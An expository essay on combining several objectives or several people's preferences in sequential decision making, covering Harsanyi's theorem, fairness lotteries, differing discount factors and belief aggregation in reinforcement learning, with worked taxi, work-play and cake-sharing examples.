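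The two defences therefore support different rules. Adding the ride counts is easy to compute but can never select (1, 1). Adding their square roots can select it and still fits the expected-utility arguments, but the taxi then has to keep a record of how many rides it has given in each neighbourhood.

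## Should the rule be applied before or after averaging over chance?

Non-linear rules raise a further problem when a plan's result depends on chance. Suppose the taxi tosses a coin at the start, then gives three rides in the first neighbourhood on heads or two in the second on tails. The result is (3, 0) or (0, 2), each with probability one-half. The owner can score this plan in two ways.

The utility of expected returns averages the return vectors first and then applies the rule. On average, the taxi gives 1.5 rides in the first neighbourhood and 1 in the second, so the Nash product is 1.5. The expected utility of returns applies the rule to each outcome first and then averages the scores. Both outcomes have a product of 0, so the average is 0.

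| Plan | Expected returns | Product of expected returns | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbourhood only | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Second neighbourhood only | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| One ride in each | (1, 1) | 1 | **1** |
| Coin toss | (1.5, 1) | **1.5** | 0 |

An owner who averages first tosses the coin, and one who applies the rule first gives one ride in each neighbourhood.

With a weighted sum, the order makes no difference. If outcome *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and returns (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), the average of the weighted sums is

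Σ *p*ᵢ(*w*₁*x*ᵢ + *w*₂*y*ᵢ) = *w*₁ Σ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *w*₂ Σ *p*ᵢ*y*ᵢ

and the right-hand side is the weighted sum of the expected returns. For the coin toss with both weights equal to 1, the average of 3 and 2 is 2.5, and so is 1.5 + 1.

### Which of Harsanyi's conditions fails?

Harsanyi's theorem allows only weighted sums because it assumes both Pareto indifference and von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions on the overall ranking. If each objective's return is treated as its utility, a non-linear rule must violate one of these assumptions, and which one depends on whether the rule is applied before or after averaging.

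The utility of expected returns satisfies Pareto indifference, since it depends only on the expected return for each objective. But it violates the independence condition, under which a coin toss between two equally good options is as good as either. For example, if utility is the product of the returns, (3, 0) and (0, 2) both have utility 0, but a fair coin toss between them has expected returns of (1.5, 1) and therefore a utility of 1.5.

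The expected utility of returns satisfies independence, but maximizing it can mean choosing an option that is worse on average for every objective. The taxi's owner chooses (1, 1) over the coin toss, although on average the toss gives more rides in the first neighbourhood and just as many in the second.

When the rule combines objectives, the decider often wants to apply it before averaging. Suppose a company prefers an even chance of meeting both objectives or neither to an even chance of meeting only the first or only the second. It has to use the expected utility of returns, because both gambles have expected returns of (0.5, 0.5) and any rule applied to those averages would rank them equally.

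### Diamond's coin toss

Welfare economists had already argued about the same choice. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to Harsanyi's use of the independence condition for social decisions. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, describe Diamond's example, in which a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. It can give the good to the first citizen or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If it finds giving the good to the first citizen, (1, 0), and to the second, (0, 1), equally good, independence implies that the toss is no better than giving it to the first. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both a fair chance.

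Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, consider one donated kidney and two patients with equal claims to it. They point out that the conflict extends well beyond Harsanyi's theory, because any theory that first values each outcome without regard to its probability, and then combines those values, implies that a lottery between the patients is no better than picking one of them.

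An American judge defended lotteries long before Diamond did. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat, and the judge at his trial said that drawing lots was the fairest way to choose the victims. Epstein and Segal add that a lottery leaves less room for corruption and prejudice.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that even if randomness had value, nature already supplies it. People receive their talents and illnesses in what he called the "great biological lottery produced by nature", so an official lottery adds nothing. Another objection is that the argument for tossing the coin applies again after every toss. Once the coin has landed, one citizen is certain to get the good, which is the situation the toss was meant to avoid. The taxi's owner has the same problem. After heads, the plan is (3, 0), with a product of 0, while a new toss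 would again give 1.5.

Epstein and Segal answer both objections by having the planner take the past into account. In their example, two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 units of utility to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 and both together are worth 3. A planner who maximises the product of expected utilities tosses a coin for health and gives each person one unit of money. Each person's expected utility is 5 + 2 = 7, so the product is 49. After the toss, the winner has 12 and the loser has 2, so the product is 24. Giving the loser all the money would raise the product to 10 × 3 = 30, so a planner who maximised it again after the toss would abandon the original plan.

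The planner can avoid this by still counting what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. In that case, the original plan would have given the current winner 2 and the current loser 12. Averaging each person's two results gives 7 each if the planner keeps to the plan, but 6 for the winner and 7.5 for the loser if the loser gets all the money. The products are 49 and 45, so the planner keeps to the plan.

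The same reasoning can be used to answer Harsanyi. If a fair natural lottery has already taken place, the people concerned no longer have equal claims, and a second lottery can make things worse. Epstein and Segal imagine a society where organ transplants are free of risk and cost. When someone's kidney fails, the government could select a random citizen and force the two to swap kidneys. They say a utilitarian would be indifferent to this, whereas someone following their rule would reject it.

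This reply has the uncomfortable implication that a planner could tell someone born with a serious illness that they had a fair chance before birth and lost. Epstein and Segal's theory doesn't require this, because it leaves open when the planner starts counting chances, but it gives no reason to choose a later date.

They also replace independence with two other conditions. When two lotteries are equally good, a 1:2 mixture of them is always as good as a 2:1 mixture, and an even mixture is better than either lottery if people disagree about which they prefer. Together with continuity and the strong Pareto condition, these imply that the overall score is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, such as their product when there are two people. A quadratic function meets the first condition because its score follows a parabola along any line of mixtures, and a parabola with equal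 ends is symmetric about the midpoint.

### Fair chances and fair outcomes

A third lottery shows that neither order captures everything people mean by fairness. It gives both people the good or neither, with equal probability.

| Lottery | Product of expected returns | Expected product |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) for certain | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 1) or (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.5 |

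Someone who cares about fair chances thinks the second lottery is better than the first, and someone who cares about equal outcomes thinks the third is better than the second, because in the third neither person ends up behind the other. The product of expected returns rises only from the first lottery to the second, and the expected product rises only from the second to the third. Averaging the two scores gives 0, 0.125 and 0.375, which fits both concerns, but the resulting rule violates Pareto indifference and independence.

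The philosopher John Broome proposed keeping the expected-utility conditions and describing the outcomes more fully. Receiving a kidney after a fair lottery would then be a different outcome from receiving it because an official picked you. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this but say its defenders still have to show how to redescribe the outcomes without contradiction. For a designer, the proposal amounts to adding procedural fairness as another objective, which needs its own weight.

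In *Assessing risky social decisions*, Fleurbaey (2006) defends judging outcomes first and proposes averaging their "equal-equivalents". An outcome's equal-equivalent is the level that would be just as good as that outcome if everyone had it. For scores of (6, 4) under the product rule, it is √24, or about 4.9.

Designers can easily miss the choice between the product and its square root, because the two rank risk-free outcomes identically and also agree when applied to expected returns. They can disagree when applied before averaging. An even chance of (1, 1) or (5, 5) has an expected product of 13 and an expected square root of 3, while a certain (3.3, 3.3) has 10.89 and 3.3, so the product ranks the gamble higher and the square root ranks it lower. A designer who applies the rule before averaging is choosing an attitude to risk as well as a ranking of outcomes. Averaging equal-equivalents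 means using the square root, which makes the designer neutral about risks that everyone shares equally.

Diamond's argument gives little support to averaging first when the inputs are objectives such as safety and cost, because objectives have no claim to a fair chance. The argument is relevant to the taxi only because people live in the two neighbourhoods.

### Does a best policy exist?

A designer who has chosen a rule and an order may still find that no policy is best. Rodriguez-Soto studies this problem for decisions with finitely many states and actions. The table lists the kinds of utility function that guarantee a best policy.

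| Order | Best from a given starting state | One policy that is best from every state |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of expected returns | Continuous functions | Strictly increasing functions of a weighted sum |
| Expected utility of returns | Continuous functions, if the policy may use memory | Weighted sums |

When the utility function is applied to expected returns, continuity is enough to guarantee a maximum. The achievable expected returns form a solid with flat faces that includes its boundary, and every continuous function reaches a maximum on such a solid.

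A utility function that rewards improvement on every objective may still have no maximum. Suppose an agent chooses once between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its utility is *x*/2 + *y*, plus a bonus of 1 if *x* is above zero. If it takes the first action with a small probability *p*, the utility of its expected returns is 2 − *p*/2. Lowering *p* raises the utility as long as *p* stays above zero, but at *p* = 0 the bonus disappears and the utility drops to 1. In practice, a designer could choose *p* = 0.001 and lose almost no utility.

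Maximizing the expected utility of returns can instead lead an agent to postpone a necessary action endlessly. In another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1000), with a discount factor of 0.1. Its utility is the sum of the two returns if both are positive and negative otherwise, so it must choose (1, 0) at least once. Choosing it only at the first step gives a utility of 112.1, only at the second 1,011.2, and only at the third 1,101.1. Each further delay increases the utility, but never choosing (1, 0) makes it negative.

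Rodriguez-Soto also claims that for continuous functions, some stationary policy maximises the expected utility of returns. A stationary policy chooses its action, possibly at random, from the current state alone. The proof relies on an unproved assumption that a stationary policy can produce any total return that another policy can.

The claim is false even where that assumption holds. Suppose an agent can earn (1, 0) or (0, 1) at every step, with a discount factor of 0.5, so its two returns add up to 2. Taking the first action once and the second at every later step gives (1, 1), with a product of 1. A stationary policy that takes the first action with probability *p* has an expected product of 8*p*(1 − *p*)/3, which is at most 2/3. Choosing at random can produce (1, 1), but it usually produces a less balanced result. The proof shows at most that one stationary policy is the best of the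 stationary ones. A best policy with memory does exist for continuous utility functions, because discounting makes distant rewards too small to affect the utility much.

### When the best policy changes along the way

A policy that is best from the start can stop being best later. In a further example from Rodriguez-Soto, an agent first collects (1, 0) and then chooses between (0, 6) and (4, 4). Its utility is the sum of the squared returns. From the start, the totals are (1, 6) and (5, 4), which score 37 and 41, so the agent should plan to take (4, 4). At the second step, the remaining rewards alone score 36 and 32, so (0, 6) is better. No policy is best from both states. A similar example shows that the problem also arises with the utility of expected returns.

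The reversal can occur even with a single objective. In an example from Rodriguez-Soto, an agent first receives 10 and then chooses between a certain 19 and an even chance of 10 or 30. Its utility function rises steeply between 10 and 20 and more gently above 20. Counting the initial 10, the gamble has the higher expected utility, 300 to 290. Without the initial 10, the certain 19 has the higher utility, 181 to 155. The utility of expected returns avoids this reversal because the gamble has the higher average in both cases, which is why the table lists more allowed functions for that order.

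Rodriguez-Soto calls such policies contradictory and criticises standard algorithms for checking performance only from the starting state. This criticism is reasonable if an agent might start in any state. It is less convincing for an agent partway through a task, because the second comparison ignores what the agent already has. If the agent in the first example remembers its (1, 0), it compares 37 with 41 again and sticks to the plan.

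### Which preferences can a utility function represent?

No utility function represents lexicographic priority over a continuous range of returns, but an agent may need only a function that has the same best policies. If the available actions earn (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), then 10*x* + *y* is highest at (1, 1), which lexicographic priority also ranks first. Rodriguez-Soto calls such a function quasi-representative and argues that one exists whenever the preference is complete and transitive and has a best policy in each state.

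The argument works for the utility of expected returns. It uses a utility function that numbers the best return vector in each state in order of preference and gives every other vector a utility of 0. But such a function would be nearly useless for training, because an agent that came close to the best policy would score no better than one that failed completely.

Diamond's example refutes the claim for the expected utility of returns. Suppose a planner prefers a fair toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) to a toss with any other probabilities. This preference can be complete and transitive, and it has a best policy. But if the first outcome has probability *p*, the expected utility is *p* × *u*(1, 0) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(0, 1). This is either highest at *p* = 0 or *p* = 1 or the same for every *p*, so it is never highest only at one-half. The proof assigns a number to each lottery directly, but the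 utilities of a lottery's outcomes already determine its expected utility.

### What the agent has to remember

An agent that maximizes the utility of its expected returns needs no memory in an endless discounted task, because some stationary policy matches the expected returns of any other policy from a given start. The agent that earns (1, 0) or (0, 1) at every step can toss a coin each time. Its expected returns are then (1, 1), the best possible under the product. But if it can revise its policy as it goes, it has to resist judging its situation afresh, as Epstein and Segal's planner did after the toss.

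With the expected utility of returns, a non-linear rule does require memory, as noted earlier. Peng and colleagues prove that the agent needs to remember only the total it has collected, not the rest of its history. If the agent is in state *s*, has collected the vector *R* and has *t* steps left, the value of its situation without discounting is

*V*(*s*, *R*, *t*) = max over actions *a* of Σ Pr(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s*′, *R* + *r*(*s*, *a*), *t* − 1)

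where *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for the action and Pr(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that it leads to state *s*′. When no steps are left, the value is the utility of *R*.

Suppose the taxi is in the second neighbourhood with one step left. Another ride brings the product to 1 if the taxi has already collected (1, 0), but leaves it at 0 if the taxi has collected (0, 1). The remaining time matters too, since a taxi with (1, 0) in the first neighbourhood needs two steps to drive across and pick someone up.

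The formula also shows that a fixed deadline prevents endless postponement, because the agent always chooses the best of finitely many actions. The formula's drawback is that *R* can take so many values, which is why Peng and colleagues need the grid described earlier.

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, also add the collected rewards to the state. They replace the reward for each step with how much that step raises the welfare score. These increases add up to the final score minus the initial one, so ordinary learning methods can handle the problem.

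Their system leaves an already trained agent unchanged and adds a small network that estimates how each action will affect welfare. The combined system is then more likely to choose actions with better estimated effects. In a simulation of sea otters and abalone, the smaller population reached higher levels with this system than with any other method tested.

The results were weaker in a task with four crops. An agent trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, to maximise the total harvest earned 700 in total and 0.01 from its worst crop. Adding the network raised the total to 804 and made the harvest slightly less unequal, but the agent still earned only 0.03 from its worst crop. An agent trained for fairness from the beginning earned 483 in total and 52 from its worst crop.

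### Which order makes a policy fair?

Peng and colleagues maximise expected welfare, as Fan and colleagues did in *Welfare and fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2022). Siddique and colleagues object that this cannot guarantee fairness and that designers must instead maximise the welfare of expected returns. Peng and colleagues in effect answer this by noting that a policy can be optimal for expected returns while its expected welfare is zero, because it does well on only one of the two objectives in each run.

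The coin-tossing taxi is such a policy. Under the generalised Gini rule used by Siddique and colleagues, with a weight of 0.8 on the lower score, the toss's expected returns score 1.1, compared with 1 for one ride in each neighbourhood. But the toss's expected welfare is only 0.5, and one neighbourhood gets no rides whichever way the coin lands.

The welfare of expected returns therefore partly protects people's chances, while expected welfare partly protects their results. In Siddique and colleagues' conservation task, results are clearly what matter, because a policy that tossed a coin to decide which species to save could balance the expected populations perfectly but would still lose one species.

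Siddique and colleagues' method also doesn't maximise the quantity they recommend. The step-by-step increases add up to the welfare of the rewards collected in one run, so training on them maximises expected welfare. They treat this as equivalent to the welfare of expected returns, although they had just distinguished the two, and they use average returns to calculate the welfare scores they report. The mismatch is less damaging than it sounds because, for a Gini rule, the welfare of expected returns is never lower than expected welfare. Raising expected welfare therefore raises the guaranteed minimum for the welfare of expected returns. But the two measures can still favour different policies, as they do for the taxi.

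### One decision or many

Rodriguez-Soto recommends the utility of expected returns when a user cares about the average of many runs, such as a commuter who uses the same navigation system every day. The expected utility of returns suits decisions where each run matters by itself, such as a patient's only chance to choose a treatment.

In the taxi example, the two orders nearly agree when the decision is repeated many times. Suppose the owner cares about the product of the two neighbourhoods' total rides over *n* battery charges. Tossing a coin at every charge gives an expected product of 1.5*n*(*n* − 1), and giving one ride in each neighbourhood every time gives *n*². The balanced plan is better for one or two charges, the plans tie at three, and the coin is better from four onwards. After 100 charges, the coin's expected product is 14,850, close to the 15,000 obtained by averaging first.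 Alternating between the neighbourhoods instead of tossing a coin gives exactly (150, 100) rides and a product of 15,000.

Averaging first is therefore a good shortcut when many runs add up to one result that the decider cares about, but a poor one when each run affects a different person. Suppose drugs are scored on effectiveness and comfort. One drug scores (10, 0) for half of patients and (0, 10) for the other half, while another scores (4, 4) for everyone. A hospital that treats thousands of people and looks only at averages would score the first drug (5, 5) and prefer it, by a product of 25 to 16. But every patient who takes that drug scores zero on either effectiveness or comfort, which makes the product 0, so someone who values the two by their product should choose the second drug.

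## What happens when the inputs differ in patience or in beliefs?

An agent that combines its objectives with a weighted sum can ignore the past only if they all have the same discount factor. Pitis gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3. Play has a discount factor of 0.5, so play tomorrow is worth half as much as play today. Work has a discount factor of 0.9, so work tomorrow is worth almost as much as work today. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

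| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | **3.20** |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice, so playing for one more day looks best again. It puts off work forever and gets 1.00, the lowest total in the table.

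Neither objective causes this problem alone, because an agent that cared about only one of them, work or play, would always choose it.

### Why the discount factors have to match

Pitis proves that no overall preference can meet all of the following conditions, provided there are at least three policies and none is a random mixture of the other two:

- Expected utility: each objective's ranking and the overall ranking meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
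- Dynamic consistency: each of these rankings orders plans for tomorrow in the same way today as it will tomorrow.
- Pareto indifference: the same condition as in Harsanyi's theorem.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for all objectives that meet the first two conditions, whatever their discount factors.
- Sensitivity: every objective can affect the overall ranking.

The first two conditions imply that the value of any plan is its immediate reward plus a discount factor times the value of what follows. This holds for each objective and for the overall preference, which has its own discount factor, γ. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the overall value is a weighted sum of the objectives' values, with the same weights in every situation.

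Now take two plans that start tomorrow and differ only in work, where the first is better by one unit. Tomorrow, the agent will value this difference at *w*, the weight on work. Today the difference is worth only 0.9 units of work, so the agent values it at 0.9*w*. But the overall preference discounts tomorrow's difference by γ, which makes it worth γ*w* today, so γ must be 0.9. By the same argument, two plans that differ only in play require γ to be 0.5, which is a contradiction.

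Pitis avoids the contradiction by letting the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. If both weights start at 1, they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work on the second day. Always working is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent starts working on the second day, as planned.

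This repair requires little memory, because the agent stores one number for each objective and updates it at every step instead of storing its whole history. The theorem does not determine γ, because multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change any of the agent's choices. Pitis warns that setting γ is a question about values, and that researchers should not accept an answer merely because it seems to work.

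### Groups with different discount factors

Economists found the same problem in groups that share a budget. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a couple, Constantine and Patience, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. The couple chooses the option with the higher total utility. Getting 10 units each today is worth 20 in total, while getting 15 each tomorrow is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both rewards come a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15.

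Such a group always seems more patient about the distant future than about the present, because the less patient members' weights on future rewards shrink faster. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward *t* periods away is 1/(1 + *t*). This is hyperbolic discounting, which researchers often use to describe people who give in to temptation. Jackson and Yariv suggest that these people may be combining several motives with different discount factors.

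A single compromise discount factor doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three people have discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, and everyone receives the same rewards over three periods.

| Rewards | Value at factor 0 | Value at factor 0.5 | Value at factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | **17.5** | 30 |
| Y: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | **31** |
| Z: 12, 4, 13 | **12** | 17.25 | 29 |

The first and third people both prefer Y to X, but if they formed a group and used their average discount factor, 0.5, the group would rank X above Y. Majority voting among all three people doesn't produce a consistent ranking, because Y beats X, Z beats Y and X beats Z.

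Jackson and Yariv prove that the problem is general. If everyone has a different discount factor, any smooth collective utility function that respects unanimity and is time-consistent in their sense must follow one person's preferences alone. Their theorem holds for any fixed set of discount factors, so it is not undermined by Hurley's objection that a criterion could not have ranked the same options differently. That objection is relevant to Pitis's use of unrestricted domain, however.

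Zuber (2011) reaches a similar conclusion in *The aggregation of preferences* for social preferences that do not depend on history. If these preferences respect unanimity and are time-consistent, they must be a weighted sum of individual utilities that are themselves additive. They can treat near and distant periods alike only if everyone has the same constant discount rate.

### What does consistency mean?

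These results seem to rule out Pitis's repair, but they assume more than that a group sticks to its plans. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, separate three properties:

- Time consistency: a plan that is best today is still best tomorrow.
- Time invariance: the group ranks possible futures in the same way whatever the date.
- Stationarity: on any given date, delaying two streams of rewards by the same amount doesn't change how the group ranks them.

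Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. A weighted sum that counts people with different discount factors can't be stationary, so it must also lack either consistency or invariance. Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency includes invariance. Millner and Heal give up invariance and derive the same formula as Pitis, in which a person with initial weight *w* and discount factor β has a weight proportional to *w*β^*t* after *t* periods.

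Jackson and Yariv asked subjects to choose streams of rewards for groups with different discount factors. Three-quarters showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. But according to *Collective Intertemporal Choice* (Millner and Heal, 2016), subjects in a later version of the experiment made each choice only once. They couldn't revise a plan after its first reward arrived, so their choices show that their preferences weren't stationary, but not that they would have abandoned their plans.

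### The price of keeping to the plan

Adjusting the weights gives more and more control to the most patient objective or person. After ten days, the weight on play is about 0.3% of the weight on work. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) describes models of economic growth in which any Pareto-optimal plan that gives everyone some weight eventually drives the consumption of everyone except the most patient person towards zero, even if the difference in patience is tiny. With equal initial weights and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.96, the less patient person's weight falls to about 35% of the other's after 100 periods and to about 0.5% after 500.

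This isn't always unfair, because the less patient people get more at the start. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly while Bertha saves. A planner who still gave them equal weights ten years later would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would probably object that Ada has already had her share. A planner who adjusts the weights to account for this leaves Bertha's savings alone.

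The case for adjusted weights is weaker when different people live with the consequences. If a country finds oil, each generation decides how much to extract, and later generations never agreed to the first one's plan. Millner and Heal think fixed weights may describe such decisions more accurately, but they don't claim this makes the decisions right.

Pitis proposes two compromises for agents that serve several generations. One is to reset the weights every *N* steps. The other is to mix some of the current generation's preferences into the weights at each step:

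new weight = η × (old weight × objective's discount factor / γ) + (1 − η) × current generation's weight

If η is 1, decisions always follow the first generation's preferences, and if η is 0, each generation ignores the past. Pitis tested this rule on an agent that at first prefers to play every day but, over ten days, comes to prefer playing once every ten days. The last column gives the value of the resulting plan according to the first day's preferences.

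| η | What the agent does | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

At 0.98, the compromise loses almost nothing when judged by the first day's preferences, because they heavily discount what happens after day 50. This makes the compromise attractive, but someone still has to choose η, which means deciding how long one generation may bind the next.

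### Agreement for opposite reasons

Differing beliefs about probabilities create a similar problem. Jackson and Yariv note that disagreements about probability resemble disagreements about discounting, because expected utility weights each possible state of the world just as a discounted total weights each period.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will decide how to share a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's camera and 10% sure it will look green. Bob has the probabilities reversed. They could tell the robot to split the cake, which gives each a utility of 20, or they could bet on the color, so that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27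 from the bet, so both prefer it.

Both prefer the bet only because they disagree about the probability of red. The bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever the true probability is, while splitting the cake produces 40. A planner who adds their utilities and has a single set of beliefs will therefore always split the cake, against the wishes of both.

Harsanyi's theorem fails here because no single probability of red is consistent with both people's preferences. Suppose the planner assigns red a probability *p*. Alice and Bob agree about the odds of a coin toss, so for gambles on coins the theorem still makes the overall utility a weighted sum of theirs. Now consider gambles on the colour that affect only Alice. To her, one extra unit of utility if the cake looks red is exactly as good as nine extra units if it looks green. Bob is indifferent as well, so by Pareto indifference the planner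 must be too. This means that *p* = 9(1 − *p*), so *p* is 90%. By the same reasoning, gambles that affect only Bob require *p* to be 10%. The planner can meet both requirements only by giving either Alice or Bob no weight.

In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved an early theorem of this kind for groups that combine their members' beliefs and utilities separately. In 1995 Philippe Mongin proved that the conflict remains even if the group doesn't combine them separately. Replacing expected utility with a more flexible theory of uncertainty doesn't seem to help. In a note on Harsanyi's theorem, Zuber considers a wide class of such theories and finds that aggregation is impossible unless everyone maximises expected utility and shares the same beliefs.

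Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler responded in 2004 by weakening the Pareto condition. In their example, two men agree to a duel because each is confident of winning. Suppose winning is worth 1 to each man, losing is worth −5 and not fighting is worth 0. If both are 90% sure of winning, each expects 0.4 from the duel. But exactly one of them will lose, so the total will be −4, and a planner seems to have little reason to respect their agreement.

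Their weaker condition requires the planner to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the events that determine the outcome. It applies to a coin toss for the cake but not to a bet on its colour. Under some technical assumptions, the planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities, and the planner's probabilities must be a weighted average of theirs. The two sets of weights can differ. If the planner gives Alice's and Bob's beliefs equal weight, the planner's probability of red is 50%. The bet then gives each of them an expected utility of only 15, so the planner splits the cake.

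### Shifting weight to the better predictor

Critch keeps the full Pareto condition and gives up fixed weights instead. A policy is Pareto optimal in this setting if no other policy is better for both parties, with each party judging by their own beliefs. Critch proves that such a policy must use each party's own beliefs to estimate what that party will gain. It must also adjust the parties' weights as observations come in:

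new weight ∝ old weight × probability that the party gave to what the agent observed

If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake looks red, their new weights are proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If the cake looks green, Bob gets it by the same calculation, so the robot carries out their bet. With fixed weights, the robot would have no reason to treat red and green cakes differently, and Critch shows that any fixed-weight policy gives at least one of Alice and Bob an expected utility below 27.

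The proof combines the two parties' views into a single decision problem. In this problem, a hidden coin toss decides whether the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, or works as Bob believes and only his counts. Each party's initial weight is the probability that the coin lands in their favour. Because the agent may randomise between policies, every Pareto-optimal policy is the best policy for some choice of initial weights. After each observation, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about how the coin landed, which multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to the observation.

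A planner who follows Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler uses the same update, but only for beliefs. After seeing a red cake, a planner who started with equal weights on Alice's and Bob's beliefs will trust Alice's other predictions nine times as much as Bob's. The planner still gives their utilities the original weights, so Bob doesn't lose any cake for being wrong about the camera.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the shifting weights in a simulated grid. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would work as intended. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move had a 20% chance of sending the agent somewhere else. Each successful move therefore multiplies the first party's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25. In a world where every move worked, the agent first headed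 for goal 2. After eight successes, which raise the first party's relative weight about sixfold, it turned towards goal 1. In a world where moves could fail, the first move went wrong. The first party had thought this impossible, so its weight immediately fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

Desai and colleagues also calculated what the losing party expected to gain at each step. In the run where the agent went to goal 1, the second party's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. In the other run, the first party expected to gain nothing after one move. Desai and colleagues point out that a losing party may be tempted to stop cooperating. The policy is attractive when the parties sign the agreement, but they need a way to make sure the loser honours it.

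### What if the agent knows better?

Pitis objects that this kind of bargain is worse for society when the agent has better information than the people it serves. Suppose the robot knows that the cake is equally likely to look red or green. By the robot's beliefs, the bet gives Alice and Bob 15 each and splitting the cake gives them 20 each, so a policy that is Pareto optimal by Alice and Bob's beliefs is worse for both of them. Pitis suggests trying to unify the probabilities, for example by using the agent's probabilities to judge everyone's interests.

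If the robot can convince Alice and Bob to share the same beliefs, the weights will stop moving and the robot will split the cake. Critch assumes that the parties already know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and calls this assumption critical. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she should want to learn from him before she bets.

The difficult case is when Alice and Bob don't believe the robot. Critch considers parties, such as two countries, that might build competing systems if they can't agree on a shared one. They may reject a machine that won't honour their bets, however accurate it is. But if the robot is already responsible for looking after both people, it has little reason to leave them worse off because of a mistake it can see in their beliefs. Whether it should honour their bets therefore depends on whether their consent or their welfare matters more.

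Because the weights shift, people may also misreport their beliefs to gain influence, as Critch notes. Critch adds that a Pareto optimal agreement isn't necessarily fair, since a policy that serves only Alice is also Pareto optimal.

### One decider with several objectives

Different discount factors can cause trouble for a single decider, as the example of work and play shows. But the decider can change those discount factors, because they belong to objectives rather than to people. A planner serving several people lacks this option, since Alice might reasonably complain if the planner ignored her impatience.

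The designer should first ask why the factors differ. Suppose future play counts for less because there is a 4/9 chance each night that the playground will close permanently. The designer can include the risk of closure in the model and use a discount factor of 0.9 for both objectives, since 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5. The best plan is then to play until the playground closes and work afterwards. It is worth 3.4, and the agent has no reason to abandon it.

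If there is no such reason, the designer can still choose one discount factor for everything, but should then recheck the weights. With a factor of 0.9 for both objectives and no risk of closure, always playing is worth 5 and always working is worth 3, so the agent is now consistent but never works.

Chambers and Echenique, in *On Multiple Discount Rates*, propose three rules for a decider who is unsure which discount factor is right. The first ranks one stream of rewards above another only if it is better under every plausible factor. The other two rank streams by their average or their lowest discounted value across those factors. The first rule often leaves options unranked. In the earlier table, X is better than Y for factors between about 0.21 and 0.79 and worse outside that range, so a decider who considers both 0.5 and 0.9 plausible can't rank them by this rule.

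Differing beliefs are mainly a problem for groups, but they can also affect a single decision-maker who relies on experts. For example, a company's safety engineer may forecast accidents while its sales manager forecasts revenue, and the two may disagree about how many people will use the product. The company should settle on one forecast of usage before it combines the objectives. If the engineer's predictions turn out to be more accurate, the company has a reason to trust the engineer's next forecast more, but not to give safety more weight.

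## How should several people with several objectives each be combined?

Friends choosing a holiday together have to combine several objectives and also the preferences of several people. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the friends will all get the same holiday and agree on what matters, such as hours of sun and nearby museums, but disagree about how much each thing matters.

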